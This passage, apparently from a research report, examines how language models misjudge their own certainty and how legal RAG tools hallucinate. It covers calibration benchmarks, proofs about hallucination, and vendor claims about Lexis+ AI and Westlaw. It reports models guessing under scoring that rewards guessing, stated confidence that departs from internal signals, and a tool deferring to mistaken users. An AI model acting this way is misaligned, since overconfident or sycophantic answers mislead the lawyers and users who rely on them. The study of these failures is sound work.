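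ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. The Brier scores alone are weak support for this, since the top two models tie to three decimal places and each varied more than that between runs. The fourth column makes a better case. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the same Brier score with fewer correct answers, because its confidence scores improved on a constant by 0.079 and Gemini's by only 0.040. Further down the list, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are almost equally accurate, at 69.4% and 69.0%, but Gemini's ECE is twice as high (0.198 against 0.096).

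Every model answered the same questions, so comparisons between generations are fair. The Brier score fell from 0.191 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.149 for Opus 4.5 and 0.103 for Opus 4.6, and from 0.251 to 0.183 and 0.145 across the three Sonnet models. Higher accuracy explains part of this, but the ECE also fell between the first and last model in each line. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. The exception to the trend is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is newer than the Gemini 2.5 models but worse calibrated than either, mostly because it was severely overconfident on spatial questions and questions about the wording of texts.

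The same models do worse on a much harder test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of expert-level academic questions, and Scale Labs' leaderboard of the same name tracks both accuracy and calibration on the final 2,500. Question writers could submit only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. At the first release, calibration errors were above 80% and accuracy was below 10%. Because the models gave so few correct answers, errors that large had to be mostly overconfidence.

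The leaderboard uses root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. Some of the decline since then follows from rising accuracy. If a model's stated confidence were always 100%, its calibration error would equal its share of wrong answers and would fall whenever its accuracy rose. The last column below gives that share for each model. The August 2025 results come from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, with model names from the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The article's February and May 2026 versions reproduce the later results.

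| Date | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | If always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 21.6% | 72% | 78% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |

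Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was more than twice as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, but its calibration error was only about three points below that of a model that never expressed doubt. GPT-5.4 Pro had nearly the same accuracy and was much better calibrated. By November 24, 2026, the most accurate entry on Scale Labs' list scored 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39%. A model that was always certain would have had an error of 45% at that accuracy. The second-place entry had an accuracy of 46.5% and the lowest calibration error on the list, 20%. Models can therefore be well calibrated on very hard questions, but the leading ones aren't reliably so.

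Mistakes in the answer key may inflate these errors, because a confident correct answer counts as overconfidence if the key is wrong. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong.

### Whether models decline when they don't know

Most chatbot users never ask for a confidence score, but they do notice whether the model answers or admits that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with factual questions in six areas, including law. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer doesn't change the score. Answering with a probability p of being right changes the expected score by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so a model should answer only when p is above one half. A model that overestimates p will answer too often.

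On November 1, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score was 22 points lower than its accuracy, which means that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is about two-thirds of the questions it did not answer correctly, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%, which implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly. It gave fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 but was far better at declining to answer when it did not have the correct one. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

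A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it declines to answer nearly every question. That is probably how MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, reached 1%, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis reported around September 2026.

Net scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best score was 13, for Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score was 33 by April 2026, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 44 around September, for GPT-6 Astra. Higher accuracy did not always come with a greater tendency to decline when unsure. In the April results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20, so it must have given a wrong answer, rather than declining, on about 86% of the questions it didn't get right. Version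 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models scored lower as a result, so the November 2026 figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

### Why these results don't form one trend line

Calibration scores from different benchmarks can't show whether newer models have improved, because the same model's score varies too much between benchmarks. Compared with GPT-4's pooled ECE of 0.190 on legal questions, GPT-5 looks about three times better calibrated on ConfidenceBench, where its ECE is 0.067, but worse on Humanity's Last Exam, where its calibration error is 0.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro varies even more, from 0.025 on LifeEval to 0.198 on ConfidenceBench and 0.72 on Humanity's Last Exam. These differences are larger than most of the differences between generations.

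The form of a question can be enough to cause large calibration errors. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) gave GPT-4o the same 4,326 short factual questions twice, first without answer options and then with the correct answer and three false ones. With options, its accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.450 to 0.037. But options don't guarantee good calibration, since GPT-4o's ECE was 0.50 on the LSAT puzzles, which offer five. Lawyers mostly ask questions without options, so multiple-choice tests may make models look better calibrated than they are in legal use.

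The error measures differ too. RMS calibration error gives extra weight to large gaps and is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins. The 100 legal answers in the earlier ECE example have an ECE of 0.22 and an RMS error of 0.24. A Brier score also depends on how uncertain the answers are, and a net score on AA-Omniscience does not use probabilities.

How confidence is measured matters most for the legal evidence. Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and the two Llama models. The token probabilities tended to be higher and usually had the larger ECE, but the models had often already written their answer in the reasoning, which raises the probability of repeating it. Dahl and colleagues used sampling agreement, which can respond differently to difficulty. For example, GPT-4's answers about who wrote an opinion varied more for the lower courts,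 where it was also wrong more often. Stated confidence in the newer tests usually falls too little as questions get harder, so a current model might write "90%" beside the name of a district judge while giving a different name in every sample.

To update the legal figures, researchers would have to ask current models the same case questions and measure again how often their sampled answers agree. They could not repeat the test exactly on models where the temperature setting has no effect.

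## Why models misjudge their own certainty

Errors in a model's confidence arise at several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text, which leads to some false answers but tends to leave its probabilities well calibrated. Post-training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions, and often worsens its calibration. The usual test scoring then rewards guessing over declining to answer. The confidence a model states can also differ from the accuracy its internal activity would predict.

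The results on pretraining and scoring are mathematical proofs that rely on simplifying assumptions, while those on post-training and stated confidence come mainly from experiments on small models. None of this research used Dahl and colleagues' questions about federal cases, so the role of each of these causes in the legal results is an inference.

### How pretraining leads to false answers

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a model whose probabilities match its training text must generate some false statements, even if the text contains none. The proof covers arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts. The paper's examples include what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, and a legal example is the page on which a district court opinion begins. The proof doesn't cover arithmetic, because a model can learn the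 rules.

The proof uses Alan Turing's estimate of how often something new will turn up. Suppose each training document states one fact, and 40% of the documents state a fact found in no other document. About 40% of further documents will then state facts missing from the training text. A model that matches the text must therefore give about 40% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

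With a probability of at least 99%, the following bound holds:

H ≥ M − C − 300 × (T / F) − 7 / √n

The table explains the terms, with invented figures for a model that generates citations of district court cases.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Share of generated statements that are false | To be calculated |
| M | Facts that appear exactly once in training, divided by n | 0.40 |
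| C | Miscalibration, or the distance between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the text | 0.05 |
| T / F | True facts of this kind divided by plausible false ones | 1 / 100,000 |
| n | Number of training documents | 1,000,000 |

The bound is 0.40 − 0.05 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 0.34, so at least 34% of the model's citations would be false. The bound does not imply errors about a leading Supreme Court case, which thousands of documents cite. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about references to published articles, and suggest that errors about such facts may come from a model's limited capacity. Dahl and colleagues found fewer hallucinations about prominent cases, which is consistent with the bound but could also be because models remember repeated facts better.

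The proof assumes that training documents are independent, that each states at most one fact, that the world doesn't change, and that nobody gives the model a prompt. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Court citations violate this last assumption because reporters publish cases in roughly chronological order, so the year narrows down the volume. Kalai and Vempala allow for such patterns by multiplying the third term by the ratio between the most likely unseen statement and the average one. A ratio of 10 would raise that term from 0.003 to 0.03 and lower the bound to about 0.31.

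The bound is useless for questions with few possible answers. If the only choices are "affirmed" and "reversed," there is one false answer for each true one, and the third term is 300. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can decline to answer. There, the third term is 2 divided by the number of wrong answers per question. With 3,000 wrong judges to choose from, it would be 0.0007, compared with 0.1 in the original bound. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can come close to the minimum error rate, so the bound can't be much higher.

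A separate proof for multiple-choice questions relates a model's errors to how well it can tell valid answers from invalid ones. With two choices, the model's error rate when answering is at least as high as the lowest error rate that models of its type can reach when sorting answers into valid and invalid.

### Calibration over text and confidence in an answer

In the legal tests, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and Vempala instead call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with probability z also appear in the text with an average frequency of z. A model can meet Kalai and Vempala's condition and still generate many false statements, without being overconfident about any of them.

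Suppose a model has learned nothing about a case's citation and gives each of 100,000 candidates a probability of 0.00001. Whichever one it writes is almost certainly false, but the probability it gave that candidate was accurate. PaLM 2 came close to this on district court citations, where almost all its answers were wrong but its confidence scores were almost perfectly calibrated. The bound therefore explains why models make false statements, but their overconfidence in those statements must have another cause.

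A model can also be overconfident because its training text is wrong or out of date. If 80% of the training passages on a point of law state a rule that a court has since overturned, a model that reproduces those proportions will state the old rule about 80% of the time. Its sampling agreement will be about 0.8, even though its most common answer is wrong. Kalai and Vempala's assumptions exclude this case, but lawyers regularly encounter overturned rules.

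Pretraining encourages calibration on the training text because of how it penalizes errors. The penalty for each passage is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model gives 50% of its probability to a group of statements that make up 40% of the text. Lowering the group's share to 40% would reduce the average penalty for choosing between this group and everything else from 0.693 to 0.673, so further training should push the model in that direction. Kalai and colleagues proved this for a single group, the statements whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, and calibration on that group is a weaker condition than a low ECE.

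Experiments suggest that the calibration often carries over to answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested base models, which have only been pretrained, and grouped their answers by meaning rather than wording. They were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Agreement among sampled answers should therefore be a reasonable guide to a base model's accuracy, at least on questions like those in the test. But lawyers use models that have also been post-trained.

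### What post-training does to calibration

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can damage calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, which both of Kalai's papers reprint. The plots compare the probability GPT-4 gave to its chosen letter on multiple-choice questions with how often that letter was correct. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterward. Kalai and Vempala interpret the change as a trade-off for fewer hallucinations, but the plots cover only one model and one kind of question.

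Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers under the same kind of penalty as in pretraining. Developers then train it on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

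*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that Mistral-7B was significantly miscalibrated after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but better calibrated as a base model or with supervised fine-tuning alone. It attributes the difference to DPO's penalty, which is not a proper scoring rule, unlike those used in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the four methods it compared. Calibration errors after preference training can be large. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.252 on medical questions for a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

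Rewarding correct answers can make a model overconfident. Suppose the probabilities in the earlier example of the nineteenth-century opinion are accurate, at 0.6 for Story, 0.3 for McLean and 0.1 for Taney. A model that names each justice at those rates will be right 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), while one that always names Story will be right 60% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the model toward always naming Story. This raises its sampling agreement from 0.6 toward 1, but the chance that Story is correct stays at 0.6. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

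Reward models can also raise stated confidence directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from a test set for reward models, with one better answer in each pair, and added a random high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence score to each answer. When two copies of an answer differed only in confidence score, the reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward, even for the worse answer in a pair. When the worse answer had the high confidence score and the better answer had the low one, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they did without confidence scores. The experiment used numerical scores, so it doesn't prove that reward models also favor confident prose.

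Leng and colleagues then measured how reinforcement learning changed the ECE of stated confidence. They trained one version of Llama 3 8B on ordinary prompts. They trained another with the same reward model, but a quarter of its single-turn prompts also included a request for a confidence score. The table gives the results when the models answered without reasoning first.

| Test | Before RL | RL with ordinary prompts | RL with some confidence prompts |
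|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 |
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning worsens calibration, but their results for Llama are mixed. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in nine of 12 comparisons, including tests in which the model reasoned first. When the training included confidence prompts, the ECE rose in nine of 12. This suggests that the reward model's bias does the most harm when the answers it rates include confidence scores. For Mistral 7B, ordinary reinforcement learning changed the ECE only slightly, raising it in some comparisons and lowering it in others.

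A model's ECE can fall even when its stated confidence rises. After training, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K with reasoning rose from 55% to 74%, and its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If all of the error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence also rose, from about 98.5% to 99.6%. Its calibration improved because its accuracy moved closer to a confidence level that was nearly always at the maximum.

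Post-training doesn't always harm calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% were correct, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on ConfidenceBench despite extensive post-training. The outcome seems to depend on what the training rewards, and some newer methods directly reward accurate confidence scores.

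### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers survive post-training partly because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know." A guess with a 10% chance of being correct has an expected score of 0.1, while declining to answer scores 0. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this kind of grading, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

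They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

and this is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3, so an answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The model should decline. (Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which appears to be a slip, since their formula gives 3.)

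| Chance of being correct | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The net score on AA-Omniscience corresponds to the column for t = 0.5. For legal citations, a lawyer would want a much higher threshold, perhaps 0.9 or more. If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model scores highest by answering in every row.

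The arithmetic is certain, but Kalai and colleagues only inferred that it explains how real models behave. They didn't train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. The argument is strongest for reasoning models, because developers often train them with right-or-wrong grading as the reward. Still, models don't always follow the incentive to guess. GPT-4 declined to give most of the district court citations, and Gemini 4 Argon rarely answered wrongly on AA-Omniscience.

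The incentive to guess also doesn't explain overconfidence in stated scores. A benchmark that counts only correct answers rewards guessing, but it doesn't reward stating confidence accurately. A model that answered correctly and wrote "10%" beside the answer would still get full credit.

### Why stated confidence departs from internal signals

Models carry information about how likely they are to be correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on a range of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. In another test, they showed a model several of its own answers to a question and measured the probability it gave to one of them being true. Accuracy was higher on the questions where this probability was above 0.5. They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question, and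 the predictions changed when the prompt included source materials or hints. But replacing one of the multiple-choice options with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration.

These measures mostly use the model's internal probabilities rather than its stated confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, investigated how the two are related in small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Miao and Ungar fitted two weighted sums of these numbers, known as linear probes:

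1. The accuracy probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that asked only for an answer.
2. The confidence probe predicted the confidence the model would state, using activations from a prompt that asked only for a confidence score.

Both probes worked on new questions. For the Qwen base model, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and the confidence probe up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

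Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions line up. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the two probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so two random directions would also be nearly at right angles, and the probes' directions were about as unrelated as random ones. Miao and Ungar repeated the comparison with ten directions for each quantity instead of one. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 degrees for random sets.

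Their other results are less clear-cut. When they instead took the difference between average activations for high and low confidence, and did the same for accuracy, the two directions partly agreed if the prompt asked only for confidence, with a cosine similarity that reached 0.26. If the prompt also asked the model to solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this reversal to reasoning, but written reasoning can't have caused it, because their prompt asked for the confidence score before the solution and they recorded the activations before the model wrote anything. The request to solve the problem may have caused it.

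Miao and Ungar also changed the activations to test for cause and effect. Adding or subtracting the confidence direction moved Mistral's average stated confidence on math problems from 65% to as high as 99% or as low as 23%. This is good evidence that the direction controls the stated number. They conclude that models contain the information they need but don't report it. That conclusion applies to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and questions with checkable answers. Miao and Ungar also cite a less negative result from Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities.

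Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models almost never state low confidence. They sampled ten responses per math question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers had high confidence. When they trained Qwen3-8B with a penalty for inaccurate confidence, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. The model moved between a few high confidence values but didn't learn to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. On a harder set of math questions, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

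Using a simplified model of training, in which the language model chooses from a fixed list of confidence values, Wang and colleagues proved that such habits are hard to change. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of each value according to the rewards that value earns, so the probability of a rarely written value hardly changes. If the model writes "95%" in all but a fraction ε of its responses, the total size of the training signal is at most 2ε. When 98% of responses say "95%", ε is 0.02 and the limit is 0.04, even if "40%" would earn a much better reward.

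A model's choice of words can be as poor a guide as its numbers. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had another model rate how decisively a reasoning model worded each step of its work. They compared these ratings with three measures of the reasoning model's internal confidence: one based on its hidden activations, one on token probabilities, and one on how often resampled steps were consistent with the original. Their tests included legal reasoning tasks from LegalBench and questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

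| Model and test | Accuracy | Decisive wording | Hidden activations | Token probabilities | Resampled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LegalBench | 76% | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, HLE | 6% | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| QwQ-32B, LegalBench | 82% | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 11% | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

DeepSeek's accuracy was 70 points lower on HLE than on LegalBench, but its wording was just as decisive. The internal measures fell only slightly or rose, and they often disagreed with one another. They describe individual steps rather than the chance that the final answer is correct, and the scale of the token measure is arbitrary. Even so, the table suggests a limit to the claim that models "know" when they are wrong. Miao and Ungar found a strong internal signal by fitting a probe to questions whose answers they had already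 checked, and measures without that fitting may miss the signal.

### Why repeated errors look certain

Sampling agreement detects errors that vary from one reply to the next. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, and the disagreement was a useful warning. They then asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK." In ten attempts, the model answered either "2" or "3," although the correct answer is 1. One of these wrong answers must have appeared at least five times, giving it an agreement score of 0.5 or higher.

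The model had not learned the birthday, so it had no information favoring one date over another. The letter count went wrong for the same reason every time: a token such as "EEP" doesn't show its individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got the count right by spelling out the word first.

Legal questions can produce both kinds of error. A model that doesn't know a page number will make different guesses across samples, while a famous judge's name, an overturned rule or a false premise in the question can lead it to give the same wrong answer in every sample. A misleading passage that a search tool adds to each prompt could do the same. Post-training may add to the problem by concentrating probability on the most likely answer, although none of these studies measured how much it contributed to the legal results.

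Researchers can't tell whether a model's answer is correct by taking more samples. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, its score will average 0.9 whether the researcher takes ten samples or 10,000. Taking more samples only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model repeats the answer. To find out how often such answers are correct, someone has to check them against an outside record.

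## What retrieval does to errors and confidence in legal tools

Retrieval makes false legal answers less common but doesn't eliminate them. A model that answers from memory may invent a case, while a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) tool is more likely to misstate the holding of a real case, or to cite one that has been overruled or comes from the wrong jurisdiction. The main tests of commercial legal tools counted errors but did not measure confidence. The evidence on confidence comes from experiments with small open models, mostly on non-legal questions.

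### How a RAG tool can go wrong at each step

One question in the test by Magesh and colleagues asks whether, in the Sixth Circuit, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. The Sixth Circuit is one of the regional federal courts of appeals, and other circuits may have answered differently. A RAG tool could go wrong at any of four steps:

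1. Search: the tool looks for passages that resemble the question. It may miss the controlling case because the opinion describes the problem in other words.
2. Selection: the tool passes a few of the results to the model. A passage from another circuit, or from a case that a later court overruled, may match the question closely.
3. Drafting: the model writes an answer from the passages and from what it learned in training. It may report the losing side's argument as the court's ruling.
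4. Citation: the tool attaches sources. It may attach a real case to a sentence that the case doesn't support.

Magesh and colleagues found examples of all four in three commercial tools: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

Legal research tools often retrieve the wrong source because its wording resembles the query's. A question about the "moral wrong doctrine," which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, led Lexis+ AI to a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated concept. Asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge decided. Finding the right source can also take legal analysis. Given a bar exam question about whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material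 on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the issue was negligence.

A legal database also holds many documents that were correct when written but are now out of date. *People v. Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.*, an earlier California decision on searching a car for a driver's identification, but Lexis+ AI described *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *Lopez* in support. Westlaw's tool claimed that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

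In the drafting step, Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*. It also described a company's promise to its users in *Bragg v. Linden Research* as the court's ruling, although the passage it cited made clear that the promise was the company's.

Drafting errors can occur because a model may not rely on the passages it receives. Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoLex*, address this by making a model copy more from its sources when it is unsure. For each token, they combine the model's own probabilities with probabilities based on copying from the source:

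p = λ × p(model) + (1 − λ) × p(copy)

The weight λ is 1 when the model is certain of the next token and falls to about 0.37 when every token is equally likely. The method beat earlier ones on five legal datasets, especially for long answers, but the tests used documents already known to be relevant, which removed most search errors. The method also handles overconfidence poorly, because the model copies least when it is confident, even if it is wrong.

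A missing citation can hide the source of a mistake. Westlaw's tool several times stated a rule from an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after drafting and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, lawyers can't trace the claims most likely to be false.

For each tool, the table shows the share of hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. Some answers had more than one cause. The researchers couldn't see inside the software, so they inferred the causes by comparing the answers with the lists of retrieved documents.

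| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Most of Westlaw's errors involved bad reasoning, often about a relevant source, so checking the search results would catch more of Lexis+ AI's errors than Westlaw's.

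### Error rates in 2024

Magesh and colleagues publicly registered their 202 questions on March 22, 2024, before testing, so that they couldn't choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers tested Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 in March and April, and Westlaw's tool in late May. GPT-4 answered without search.

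They marked every answer by hand for correctness and groundedness. A researcher who had not seen the original marks then re-marked 48 answers and reached the same verdict on 85% of them. The last column below shows the share of answers that were hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
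| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 18% | 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI overall, but only because it gave so few complete answers. It often couldn't give one because it searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. Almost half of its complete answers were false or misgrounded, though that figure comes from fewer than 80 answers and has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

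All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* calls a substantial improvement. Dahl and colleagues, using different questions, found far higher rates in models without retrieval, averaging 58% or more for every model. But much of the improvement for the two Thomson Reuters tools came from answering less, and their complete answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

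Answer length accounts for some of the difference between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and a single false statement makes an answer a hallucination. If Lexis+ AI's errors arose at a constant rate per word, lengthening its answers to 350 words would raise its figure in the last column from 21% to about 31%. Length would then explain less than half of the gap with Westlaw. Length also affects what an answer's confidence score should be. If an answer makes ten independent statements and each is 98% likely to be correct, the whole answer has an 82% chance of containing no errors.

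The tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise. For example, Lexis+ AI recognized that a question about the time limit for suits under the False Claims Act relied on outdated law, and cited the amended statute. However, the marking was more lenient here than on other questions. A tool that declined to answer because it had found no relevant sources got credit for a correct response.

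These rates aren't estimates of how often the tools fail in everyday use, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, and only the vendors know what lawyers usually ask. The results are also from spring 2024, and Lexis+ AI's responses were already changing during the test.

### What the vendors claimed and how they replied

Vendors had made strong claims about retrieval. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, said its CoCounsel product did not make up facts because it answered from reliable sources or not at all. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval in Westlaw's tool "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero." Three months later, the researchers found hallucinations in a third of that tool's answers. The executive defined hallucination more narrowly than the researchers did, which may explain part of the difference.

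Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* quotes Thomson Reuters' objection to the first version of the study, which was that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI to research primary law (cases, statutes and regulations), although the tool was not meant for that. The objection helps to explain why 62% of the tool's answers were incomplete, but not why others were false. The company had also turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's tool, which was better suited to the task. It granted access after the first results came out, and Westlaw's tool answered accurately more often than Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated more often.

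After the test, LexisNexis released a second generation of its assistant and narrowed its claim. According to Magesh and colleagues, the company said it was promising "not perfection" but linked citations that were all free of hallucinations. The 2024 results don't apply to that version.

### Tests since 2024

The 2024 figures are still in use. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* reviewed them in April 2026, and Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *LabourCrew*, cite the range of 17% to 33% as evidence about legal RAG tools. Newer tests cover different products and measure different things, so they can't show how much Lexis+ AI or Westlaw has improved.

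The largest of these tests is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which put 200 US legal research questions to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. Accuracy made up half of the score, and an answer counted as accurate only if it was substantively correct and had no incorrect elements. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that all four AI products outscored the lawyers but struggled with questions that covered several jurisdictions. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) adds that the four products scored within four points of one another.

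In a press release, Alexi gives its accuracy as 80%, compared with 71% for the lawyers. By Vals AI's definition, this means about one in five of Alexi's answers was missing or wrong in some way. Legal research by people also contains errors, so a tool can improve on it without being perfect.

ChatGPT can search the web, so its strong result doesn't show that retrieval is unnecessary. The comparison is also limited by who took part. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders are missing, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will tend to be higher than those of the field as a whole.

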